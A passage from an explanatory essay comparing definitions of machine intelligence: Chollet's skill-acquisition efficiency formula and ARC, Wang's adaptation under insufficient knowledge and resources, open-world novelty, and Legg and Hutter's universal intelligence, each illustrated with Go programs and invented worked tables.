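The look-up program proves that great skill is possible without intelligence, but not that every trained system works the same way. Chollet thought in 2019 that the neural networks of the time were quite similar to it. Later machines might be different, but his argument about skill doesn't depend on the similarity. He accepts that a machine that learns may be intelligent, and says only that we can't tell from its results unless we know what knowledge and practice went into them.

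Chollet separates an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. AlphaZero's trained Go player is a skill program, so asking how intelligent it is would be a mistake. The training procedure is the better candidate for intelligence, and it produced strong players of three games. But it needed millions of practice games for each, and the programmers had to supply the rules.

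Chollet also uses the distinction to answer people who accuse sceptics of changing the definition of intelligence. He says these accusers confuse the process of intelligence with its product. He concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

### New to the system, or new to its developers

Generalization, in Chollet's sense, is the ability to handle situations that differ from those met before. He distinguishes four levels.

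| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that involve no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar type, after many examples | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | A whole category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
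| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

A trained Go program belongs at the local level of generalization, because the new positions it faces all come from the same game. Chollet uses "generality" for extreme generalization across the tasks that fall within human experience, and he does not think that people are general in any stronger sense. For example, we are good at finding a short route through a few dots on a page, but when asked for the longest route, we do worse than a very simple rule.

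A situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developers. A Go program might reply well to an unusual opening it has never faced because a programmer wrote in the right moves. Chollet calls this system-centric generalization, which requires only that the situation be new to the system. Developer-aware generalization requires that it also be new to the developers. This effectively treats the developers as part of the system, so the program isn't credited with their foresight.

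Chollet applies the same test to people, treating evolution as a sort of developer because it shaped our brains. We pass because we now handle situations that none of our ancestors faced while those brains were evolving.

A list of tasks that developers can read in advance cannot test how efficiently a system learns new skills, however long the list is. Chollet therefore wants testers to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

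### The formula

Chollet also gives his definition a mathematical form. During training, a learning system receives situations from a task, responds to them and gets feedback. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is its **curriculum**. The system then produces a skill program, which testers freeze and test on new situations. The **skill threshold**, θ, is the score at which they count the task as solved.

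The formula measures knowledge using algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints s. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given r as input. If r contains most of s, this length is small.

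Let S be the shortest program that reaches the threshold on a task. Chollet expresses three quantities as fractions of S's complexity.

**Priors**, P, are the share of S that the system already contains before training:

P = (H(S) − H(S | start)) / H(S)

Here "start" is the untrained system, including everything its developers built in. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task barely counts.

**Experience**, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training:

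E = Σ (H(S | now) − H(S | now, data)) / H(S)

The sum runs over the steps of the curriculum. At each step, "now" is the state of the system and "data" is what it receives. A step adds nothing if it repeats what the system has already absorbed. If a quick learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps, only those ten count, whereas all hundred count for a slow learner that needs a hundred steps to absorb the same information.

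**Generalization difficulty**, GD, is the share of S that remains unexplained even with the untrained system and the best summary of its training:

GD = H(S | R, start) / H(S)

R is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training, but it may not be enough for the test. Suppose a system has to label numbers, and in training it sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simple rule "true if above zero" fits both. If the test then includes −0.1, whose correct label is "true", the rule fails. A longer program that stored both numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. Generalization difficulty measures how much a system needs beyond R.

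A system's intelligence over a **scope**, which is a chosen set of tasks, is then

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E)]

The sum covers every curriculum C that brings the system to the threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The weight ω is the value the evaluator places on solving the task. Chollet also gives a version that replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

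A system scores higher if it reliably reaches a high standard at valued tasks that demand a lot of generalization, and lower if it needs more built-in knowledge or experience to get there. A program like Deep Blue starts with its complete solution built in (P = 1) and doesn't need to generalize (GD = 0), so it scores zero however well it plays.

### Two Go learners compared

Suppose two learning systems, Slow and Quick, reach the same rank at Go. Slow needs five million games and Quick needs 20,000. Go is the only task in the scope, ω and θ are both 1, and each system is certain to reach the rank. The score then simplifies to GD / (P + E). The values in the table are invented.

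| System | Games | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalization difficulty (GD) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Quick | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Quick with a large opening book | 20,000 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Quick with a nearly complete book | 20,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.025 |

Quick's score is ten times Slow's. Slow played 250 times as many games, but many of them would have repeated things it already knew, and the formula counts only relevant information that is still new to the learner.

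Suppose Quick's developers give it an opening book, a large store of good opening moves and replies. It reaches the same rank after the same 20,000 games, but its score falls by about two-thirds. The book adds more to Quick's priors than it removes from what Quick has left to learn from the games. It also lowers the generalization difficulty, because the developers have already dealt with much of what was new. With a nearly complete book, Quick scores only half as much as Slow, although it plays as well and has practised far less.

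The formula measures the length of programs but not how long they take to run. A short program could play Go perfectly by searching every possible game to the end, though it would never finish in practice. If that counts as a solution, any system that knows the rules already has almost everything it needs, and its score is close to zero. The formula gives sensible results for Go only if we limit it to programs that can move in a reasonable time. Chollet leaves computing time out of the main formula but says that others could add it, along with energy use and the risks a learner takes.

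### ARC Prize's definition of AGI

ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, now defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its earlier wording, in *ARC-AGI Series*, required only that a system match the learning efficiency of humans. The newer wording also requires that the system be able to learn any skill a human can, so one that learned board games as efficiently as people do but could learn nothing else would not qualify.

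This definition can lead to very different conclusions from those based on breadth. A newly built machine might count as AGI before it could do anything useful, if it could learn whatever a person can with no more practice than a person needs. A machine that did every existing job but could not learn a new one would not count. ARC Prize therefore rejects the definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, which it considers a useful goal but a bad measure of intelligence.

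AlphaZero's training procedure does not meet this definition, because it can learn very few human skills and needs millions of games for each. Showing that a system meets the definition is harder than showing that it fails, because nobody can test every skill a human can learn. ARC Prize did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI when the model achieved a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the organisation's latest test.

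### Can anyone calculate the score?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly because it uses algorithmic complexity, which no program can work out for every string. The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of algorithmic complexity. We can sometimes find a short program that prints a string, but in general we can't rule out a much shorter one.

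The result can also depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes complexities by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This is usually harmless, but generalization difficulty is a ratio, and adding a constant to both the numerator and the denominator changes it. Gurevich takes a task whose two complexities are 1 and 100, which gives a difficulty of 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million higher, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1.

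Researchers could reduce this problem by agreeing on a simple language in advance, and Gurevich accepts that this would work in principle. His main reply is that Chollet's idea does not need the mathematics. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and researchers usually treat this branch of mathematics as inspiration rather than applying it literally.

Chollet's advice on testing makes much of the formula unnecessary. He thinks it is generally impractical to measure priors in full, so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, and giving them the same tasks and the same threshold. The system that needs less experience on average to reach it is more intelligent.

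He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) along these lines. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. They then apply the rule to a new grid and have three attempts to get every square right. The puzzles involve no language and rely on basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Everyone sees the same few examples, and ARC's creators keep some puzzles secret, which makes it harder to get a good score through extensive prior training.

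ARC is still far from implementing the formula. Chollet admits that it does not measure how much generalization each puzzle requires, and that scoring answers only as right or wrong is crude. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which comes closer by counting the actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar game and using that count as a proxy for all the resources the system spends. The formula is useful as a reminder of what testers should control for, but nobody has used it to measure the intelligence of a person or a machine.

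Even a perfect measurement of learning efficiency might not be a measurement of intelligence. Gurevich agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. He put the question to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real phenomenon Chollet's model describes. Chollet says that his is not the one true definition and that he offers it to guide research, not to win general agreement. Guiding research is a good enough reason for a laboratory to adopt the definition as a target, but it doesn't show that a slow learner with enormous abilities lacks intelligence in the ordinary sense.

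### The choice of tasks

A system's score depends on which tasks are in the scope. Suppose AlphaZero's training procedure scores 0.05 on each of chess, shogi and Go. If those are the only tasks, its intelligence is 0.05. If the scope also contains 97 other human tasks that it cannot learn, the same procedure's average drops to 0.0015.

Chollet accepts this and denies that intelligence has any absolute scale. He appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. To prefer one method, we have to care about some problems more than others. Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to people, because those are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. That choice suits a definition of *human-level* intelligence, but it brings back a difficulty from the breadth view, which is that somebody has to decide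 which tasks belong on the list and how much each should count.

ARC samples a very small part of that scope. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the sharpest criticism of Chollet's approach is that its tests measure aptitude for one type of abstract puzzle. Defenders of the approach reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a machine that fails them must have a real weakness. That is reasonable, but it does not follow that a machine that solves them has no weaknesses elsewhere.

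Chollet speculated that a program that solved ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he warned that this might prove as mistaken as the hopes Allen Newell and others once had for chess. In 2019 he found no existing technique that made meaningful progress on ARC. By September 2026, *PotARCin* (2026) described the first version as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores left little room for improvement. The paper examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems.

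### Quick learners that never become good

The formula can also give strange results for a system that learns quickly and then stops improving. Suppose a system called Sprinter learns the basics of Go after a handful of games but never gets past 30% of the rank that Quick reaches. If the threshold is Quick's rank, Sprinter scores zero, the same as a system that learned nothing.

Chollet's other version, which uses the best skill each system can reach, has the opposite problem. Suppose Sprinter's priors and experience are both 0.1 and its generalization difficulty is 0.5. Its score is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for Quick, so Sprinter, the permanent beginner, ranks as more intelligent. We could halve the value of playing at a beginner's level, which would reduce Sprinter's score to 0.375, but then the ranking would depend on our opinion of how much weak play is worth.

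Chollet answers that we can't meaningfully compare the efficiency of systems that end up at vastly different levels of skill, so we should choose a threshold that all of them can reach. This prevents the absurd result, but the choice of threshold can still determine which system ranks as most efficient. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines a student who learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down, while a classmate starts slowly and overtakes her. She is the more efficient learner if the threshold is 80%, but her classmate may be if it is 99%.

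Chen is wrong to conclude that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning, because the formula adds up all the experience needed to reach the threshold, however unevenly the learner progresses. But his example shows that the question of which learner is more efficient may have no single answer. Testers could report how much experience each learner needs to reach each of several thresholds, and would sometimes have to accept that neither is ahead overall.

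### When knowledge helps a learner

Joseph Chen also objects that children learn better than adults, according to many studies, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Whether children learn better depends on the task. An adult would probably learn a new card game faster than a five-year-old, although a child may do better with the sounds of a foreign language.

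The formula makes the comparison harder because it counts an adult's relevant knowledge as priors. Suppose someone who already speaks three languages learns a fourth quickly. We might say that she has become a better learner, or that she started with an advantage. Chollet wants to discount knowledge about the world but not knowledge about how to learn, which he considers part of intelligence. In a footnote he concedes that the line between them is subjective, since knowing things makes it easier to learn more. The definition of P doesn't separate the two kinds of knowledge, because it includes anything in the untrained system that helps to specify the solution.

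Chollet's formula also assumes, for simplicity, that a system begins every task with only its built-in priors and remembers nothing from earlier tasks. People don't learn like this, and he says others could extend the formula to cover learning over a lifetime. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests something closer to lifetime learning. A model works through a long series of ARC puzzles in which the same rules return after a gap with new grids. It gets one penalty point for each extra example it requests and each wrong answer, and the full 16 points if it fails. This scoring follows Chollet's suggestion that testers should measure how much feedback a learner needs.

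The results show that a model can remember a skill without becoming better at learning new ones. One method had models write a small program for each rule and reuse it when the rule returned. On familiar rules, this reduced the points used by 65% for one model and 81% for another, compared with the same models without memory. On new rules, it produced no measurable reduction. When Lenton and colleagues instead adjusted the weaker model's network by training it to imitate the stronger one, the points used fell by 57% on familiar rules and 29% on new ones. The weaker model had become more efficient at learning new rules, but with a teacher's help, which would have to count as experience or priors in Chollet's formula.

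## The view that intelligence is coping with what one was not prepared for

Chollet's definition assumes that someone gives a learner a task, lets it practise and then tests it. In ordinary life, there is often no chance to practise. A nurse whose hospital loses power in the middle of a shift has to care for her patients without first training for that situation. Some researchers think intelligence is mainly the ability to cope with novelty, meaning a difference between what a system encounters and what it or its developers prepared for. On this view, a Go program falls short because it can only deal with a world that stays as its programmers set it up.

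### Too little knowledge and too little time

The computer scientist Pei Wang defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it has what it needs to run that procedure, mainly enough time. A pocket calculator has both for any sum that fits on its display, but a person choosing a career has neither.

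Wang arrives at this definition by contrasting minds with ordinary computing. A programmer usually states a problem exactly, finds a procedure that turns every valid input into the right output, and has a computer run it. This doesn't work when nobody can state the problem exactly, nobody knows a procedure, or the procedure would take too long. People constantly face such problems and still live reasonably well, and Wang suggests that the ability to do so is what we mean by intelligence.

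He requires an intelligent system to work under three conditions:

- **Finite capacity.** The system can process and remember only so much, so it has to decide what to spend its effort on and what to forget.
- **Real time.** A new task may arrive at any moment, including when the system is busy, and an answer loses value the longer it takes.
- **Openness.** Nobody restricts what the system may be told or asked to do, provided that the message is in a form it can take in. It should respond reasonably even if the message contradicts what it believes or the task is beyond its present skills.

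These conditions apply to the system's situation as a whole. An intelligent person can still tie their shoelaces by a routine that works every time, but Wang doesn't think such tasks require intelligence.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, disagree that limited resources belong in a definition. They say that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people don't consider trying every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem. He seems right about ordinary usage, since watching a program win at Go by searching every game to its end would teach us nothing about intelligence.

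The other half of the definition is adaptation, by which Wang means using past experience to predict the future and to make the best of limited resources. It has to happen within the lifetime of one system, so the evolution of a species doesn't count. It doesn't have to succeed, though. If the future is unlike the past, an adjustment may make things worse, but Wang still counts it as adaptive if it was reasonable given what the system had experienced.

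AlphaGo meets part of this definition during a match. Its time and computing power are limited, so it has to choose which lines of play to examine. But it accepts only Go positions, and its networks don't change between games, so during its match with Lee Sedol it learned nothing from the one game it lost. Wang says the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however great, which we call instinct in animals and computation in computers.

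### Handling novelty without help

Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, paraphrases Wang's idea as "autonomous handling of novelty". "Autonomous" means the system doesn't call its makers for help. Novelty is a matter of degree, since today's journey to work resembles yesterday's but never matches it in every detail. Thórisson points out that even an hour's walk through a city involves too many combinations of events for anyone to work out the right responses beforehand and store them in a table. An intelligent system must therefore put together new sequences of actions as it goes, and he thinks this may be the one thing only intelligence can do.

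He also finds the word "adaptation" too loose. Sand adapts to the shape of a bucket, and species adapt to their surroundings, but neither can take instructions. He proposes that the adaptation must also be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the system or someone else can impose arbitrary conditions on it. We can ask a person to wash the dishes without breaking any, or to finish before noon, and they can set themselves such conditions when their goals conflict. This makes the definition more useful for judging machines, because a system that adjusted to its surroundings but couldn't pursue a goal we gave it would be hard to compare with a person.

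In *What is Meant by AGI?*, Xu (2024) tries to find a definition that most researchers could accept. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment using limited computing resources, and general intelligence as the ability to do so in an *open* environment, which may change fundamentally and contains problems nobody specified beforehand. For Xu, an AGI is a computer that can do this and also satisfies "certain principles", which he deliberately leaves for others to debate.

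Xu's version is more lenient than Wang's in that "limited" resources may still be enough for the task, so ordinary machine learning counts as intelligent, though not as generally intelligent. It is stricter in that adaptation should tend to improve the system's performance when the environment is fairly stable.

Xu concludes that typical machine-learning systems are intelligent while they train but not while they are tested. This fits AlphaZero well but large language models less well. A language model's network usually stays fixed once people are using it, but the model can still change its answers in response to something a user said earlier in the conversation. Anyone applying Xu's definition has to decide whether that change counts as learning even if it doesn't outlast the conversation.

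### How this differs from learning efficiently

Wang and Chollet agree that intelligence is an ability to acquire skills, not the skills themselves. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) notes this overlap. They differ on the conditions under which the learning takes place.

Chollet's testers freeze a program before they measure its skill, but Wang's system keeps learning while it performs. It also gets no warning when a task changes, so it may keep using a method that no longer works until it detects the problem. And it can't start again after a mistake, just as a surgeon who makes a mistake has to continue operating on a patient whose condition is now worse. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, lost millions of games to itself in training and began each new game on an empty board.

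Wang shows part of this difference with a graph of a system's problem-solving ability, S(t), over time. A conventional program has the same ability every time it runs, so its line is flat. In machine learning, ability rises during training and then levels off. In a system that keeps adapting, ability keeps rising at a roughly steady rate. Wang identifies intelligence with the slope of the line, S′(t), rather than its height.

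Nobody can keep improving at a steady rate in a single skill. Lee Sedol probably improved more slowly at thirty than at ten because he had less left to learn, and it would be odd to infer that he had become less intelligent. Wang could answer that we should look at how quickly a system picks up many new skills, not at its progress in one it has nearly mastered. That is reasonable, but we would then have to choose the skills, just as Chollet has to choose which tasks to include.

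### Five ways to change a game of Go

Some new situations are harder to cope with than others. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) point out that people play Go on boards from 9 × 9 to 38 × 38, on boards made of triangles or hexagons, and even on a map of the English city of Milton Keynes. In a variant called NoGo, the first player to capture anything loses. Lake and colleagues argue that a skilled player can adjust to such changes without relearning the game from scratch, while AlphaGo would need a lot of reprogramming and retraining for many of them.

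The table compares an ordinary new position with three of these variants and with a harder case, in which a rule changes during the game and nobody tells the players.

| What is new | What a skilled person can reuse | What a trained Go network would need |
|---|---|---|
| A position on the usual board | Everything | Nothing |
| A 38 × 38 board | The rules and most local tactics | A design that accepts other sizes, and probably more training |
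| A hexagonal board | The ideas of liberties, capture and territory | New inputs and outputs, new rules for the search, and retraining |
| A reversed goal (NoGo) | The ability to count liberties and look ahead | A new definition of winning, and retraining |
| A rule changed in mid-game without notice | Most of their knowledge, once they work out what changed | A way to notice the change, then new rules and retraining |

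A new position is new only in a weak sense, since the program trained on millions of similar ones.

On the larger board, a person can fight for a group of stones much as before but has to rethink the overall strategy. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, because the edge already forms part of the boundary. About two-thirds of the intersections on a standard board are on the four outermost lines, compared with 38% on a 38 × 38 board, so the centre becomes much more important. AlphaGo Zero's network couldn't choose most of the moves, since it has outputs for 361 intersections and the larger board has 1,444. Lake and colleagues accept that some network designs can handle boards of different sizes, but doubt that what AlphaGo learned would carry over as flexibly as a person's knowledge does.

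On a board of hexagonal cells, a lone stone in the middle has six liberties instead of four. This makes the familiar shapes and opening sequences useless, but someone who understands why they worked can start looking for new ones. The network learned patterns on a square grid, and nothing in its training separated the reasons for a pattern from the pattern itself.

NoGo uses the same board as Go, so an unmodified Go network could still process the position and choose a move. It would choose badly, because it would still favor positions that win at ordinary Go. Making it favor losing positions wouldn't help either, because having less territory at the end is not the same as avoiding captures. Lake and colleagues discuss a similar case, the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which a player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. They conjecture that a competent player could pursue a different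 goal in the same game with little or no extra practice, because people's knowledge of how the game works is separate from their goal in playing it.

Suppose two people are playing Go on a screen and a rule changes without notice. After move 100, the software starts removing any group that is down to one liberty, rather than none. In ordinary Go, a group that surrounds two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Under the new rule, it would need three. A player who saw a group vanish too early might suspect a software fault, sacrifice a stone where little was at stake to see whether it happened again, and start protecting groups that had looked safe.

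AlphaGo Zero would take the altered board as its next input and continue. Its search would still use the old rule to predict what each move does, and no part of the program compares those predictions with what then happens on the board. Even if a programmer corrected the rule in the search, the network would still overvalue groups with two empty points until it had more training.

According to Lake and colleagues, people can adapt because they think of Go as a contest with an opponent who has the same aim, governed by rules that could have been different. They take AlphaGo's inability even to conceive of the variants as a sign that it doesn't understand the game as people do. This is plausible, but they don't report how well experts play the variants. A professional might adjust to a hexagonal board in minutes and still lose to an amateur who had practised on it for a month. The comparison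 also gives people an advantage that has little to do with Go, since we can explain NoGo to a person in one sentence, but AlphaGo can't process language.

### Noticing a change and recovering from it

Research on "open-world novelty" deals with unannounced changes in an agent's environment. In 2020 the computer scientist Pat Langley described a situation in which an agent already performs acceptably, its environment changes suddenly, and it has to work out from limited experience when the change happened and what new knowledge would make its performance acceptable again. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had begun a programme on the subject, called SAIL-ON, in 2019. Some teams invented the novelties and others built the systems, so that developers couldn't prepare a system for a particular surprise.

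Terrance Boult and colleagues propose a formal framework that defines novelty as a large enough difference from what came before. The difference can be in the world, in what an agent observes, or from what the agent has stored. Replacing Go stones with heavier ones introduces novelty in the world, but a program that receives only the stones' positions can't observe the change, and their weight doesn't affect the game.

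Detecting a change involves a trade-off between missing it and raising false alarms. Suppose a program normally wins 80% of its games and takes three losses in a row as evidence that the rules have changed. If the rules stay the same, it still has a nearly 50% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 games. If it waits for six losses in a row, false alarms become rare, but it spends longer playing by the wrong rules. A program that checks whether each move has the effect it predicted could do much better, since a single group of stones that disappears too early is stronger evidence than several defeats.

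In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues criticize most tests of intelligent systems for measuring performance at a single moment, even though adaptive systems are distinguished by their ability to change. They want testers to measure how quickly a system learns, how much it retains, how well it transfers knowledge to new tasks, and how far new learning interferes with old. They also want to know whether a system gets worse gradually or fails completely when it meets something unfamiliar.

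An invented example shows why one number isn't enough. Two programs, Steady and Nimble, each win 80% of their games until a rule changes without notice.

| Program | Before the change | First 20 games after it | Next 80 games | All 100 games after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nimble | 80% | 20% | 70% | 60% |

Steady never changes how it plays, but its old style happens to work fairly well under the new rule. Nimble does very badly at first and then recovers. If the test stops after 40 games, Steady has 20 wins and Nimble 18, so Steady looks better at coping with novelty even though it hasn't adapted. After 100 games, Nimble leads by 60 wins to 50. Bieger and colleagues suggest measuring how long a system takes to reach a chosen level of performance. If that level is a 70% win rate, Nimble reaches it after 20 games and Steady never does.

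Robustness like Steady's is valuable, and people who rely on a machine may prefer it to Nimble's early failures. But robustness is different from adaptability, and anyone who defines intelligence as coping with novelty has to specify which of the two they mean. Wang clearly means adaptability.

### Nothing copes with everything

If the rules of Go changed completely after every move, nobody could learn to play, because nothing they had learned would still be true a move later. Wang accepts that neither instinct nor intelligence works in a completely unpredictable environment. In a very stable one, he says, instinct is usually simpler and more efficient. Intelligence is better than instinct only where things change, but not too quickly or radically.

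People also cope with less novelty than we tend to think. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, call most of us "Fragile Geniuses". Without the knowledge and technology that our culture supplies, we would struggle to find food, build shelter or treat an injury. A definition that required success in every situation would exclude humans.

The obvious fix is to require a machine to cope with the kinds of novelty that people can cope with. Testers would then have to specify those kinds, and decide whether the person it is compared with works alone or has a telephone and a library. That is no easier than choosing the tasks for a breadth test, though testers have the advantage that they can describe a kind of change, such as a reversed goal, without revealing which game they will apply it to.

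A definition also has to specify whether a situation must be new to the system or to its developers, a distinction Chollet makes. Lake and colleagues took their list of Go variants from a Wikipedia page. Those variants were new to AlphaGo, which had learned only from games of ordinary Go. A language model whose training data included Wikipedia has probably read about all of them, so it might explain NoGo well without having coped with anything unfamiliar. The rule about groups with one liberty would be a better test as long as nobody had published it.

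### Weak systems that adapt

Because Wang counts the attempt to adapt and not the result, a system can be intelligent and still be very bad at everything. His reasoning program, NARS, starts with hardly any skills and is supposed to acquire them from experience. It is intelligent by his definition, while a program that plays perfect chess from a fixed table is not.

Crosby and Shevlin think this view gives too little weight to success. Their main example is the honeybee, which finds its way by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days, and a running record of its own speed and direction. With so many backups, a bee rarely if ever lacks the means to navigate. They call such a system a "Resilient Expert" and think we would naturally call it intelligent, even though it largely avoids the shortages that Wang puts at the centre of his definition. They also imagine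 a brilliant composer who can't reliably feed or dress himself. He adapts badly to ordinary life, but we wouldn't deny that he is intelligent.

The composer is not much of a problem for Wang. Nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony, so someone who writes one is working with insufficient knowledge, even if he depends on others for everyday tasks like cooking. The bee is harder for Wang to explain. He could reply that his conditions apply to a creature's whole life, and that bees face uncertainty in other ways. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this reply and ask us to imagine an expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain.

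If we call that expert intelligent because it succeeds at difficult tasks, it is harder to explain why a Go program isn't. The program also has a large store of knowledge that took a lot of training to acquire, and it rarely meets a position it can't handle. Crosby and Shevlin can avoid this problem only because they want a modest change. Success would count for something, though they don't say how much, and dealing with insufficient knowledge would remain the main theme.

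Wang treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so he doesn't need to settle this question to define *human-level* intelligence. One system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways, or adapt more efficiently. A program that always tries to adjust but hardly ever improves would be only slightly intelligent. Xu addresses the same worry more directly by requiring that performance improve in a stable environment.

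But to say that a machine is as adaptable as a human, we would have to compare it with people on some set of problems, and Wang distrusts such comparisons. A robot with different senses and experience would have different skills, however intelligent it was, so he considers it totally pointless to test its intelligence on human problems.

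## The view that the human level is the wrong yardstick

Wang objects to testing robots on human problems, and other researchers object to measuring intelligence against people at all. Ben Goertzel, one of the first to work towards AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He and his colleagues always expected machines to pass it, because they saw no reason to think that nothing could be more intelligent than humans. If they are right, we should be able to explain what a Go program lacks without mentioning people.

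### A definition with no people in it

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They based this on what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common, then put it in mathematical form.

An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is whatever it acts on, including any opponents. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. An intelligent player who noticed that the coins were biased would change the guess. Almost any task can be an environment,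 because whoever sets it up can choose what to reward.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **μ** is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's algorithmic complexity in bits, the same measure that Chollet's formula uses.
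- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would either all be zero or add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for applying this principle.

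Following a simple pattern can sometimes go badly. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who hands you a $10 note each time you say "yes", then shoots you when you say it for the thirteenth time. A person not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say "no" and survive, but only by luck. Describing this environment takes more bits than describing one in which "yes" always pays, so it has less effect on the score.

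### How a Go program scores

Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so it carries little weight in their measure, and Deep Blue collects little reward anywhere else. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and repeats the best one nine times out of ten.

The same reasoning applies to Go. The table compares a Go program with a simple learner that also remembers its last few actions. The numbers are invented. The Go program presses buttons at random because its training didn't cover how to use them.

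| Environment | Bits | Weight | Go program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons pays | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Switching between the buttons pays | 6 | 1/64 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Go | 30 | about 1 in a billion | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.039** | **0.070** |

If Go could be described in 30 bits, perfect play would add about a billionth to the program's score. A real description would need far more bits, so the contribution would be even smaller.

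This weighting gives the Go program a low score, as intuition suggests, but it would also give people almost no credit for diagnosing an illness or comforting a friend, because those tasks are complex too. A machine slightly better than us at millions of tiny puzzles could outrank us even if it couldn't follow a conversation. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how people would score. Because much of the brain deals with information from our particular senses, they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us.

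Nobody can calculate a machine's universal intelligence exactly, because K is as impossible to calculate here as it is in Chollet's formula. Legg and Hutter reply that they have offered a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians define such a sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can look for every pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes some list of tests, anyone could construct a regular sequence that passed. Testers could still estimate universal intelligence by using randomly generated short programs as environments. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical version of this approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the original measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a longer calculation can approach the answer, but nobody can tell how close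 it is.

The choice of programming language also affects the score, as it does with Chollet's. If the language had a three-bit command meaning "a game of Go", Go would have a weight of 1/8, and the Go program in the table would easily beat the simple learner. Legg and Hutter recommend a very simple language and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they concede there is no elegant solution.

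In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland go further, pointing out that any set of preferences amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing human tasks, but their choice of language still determines which tasks count most.

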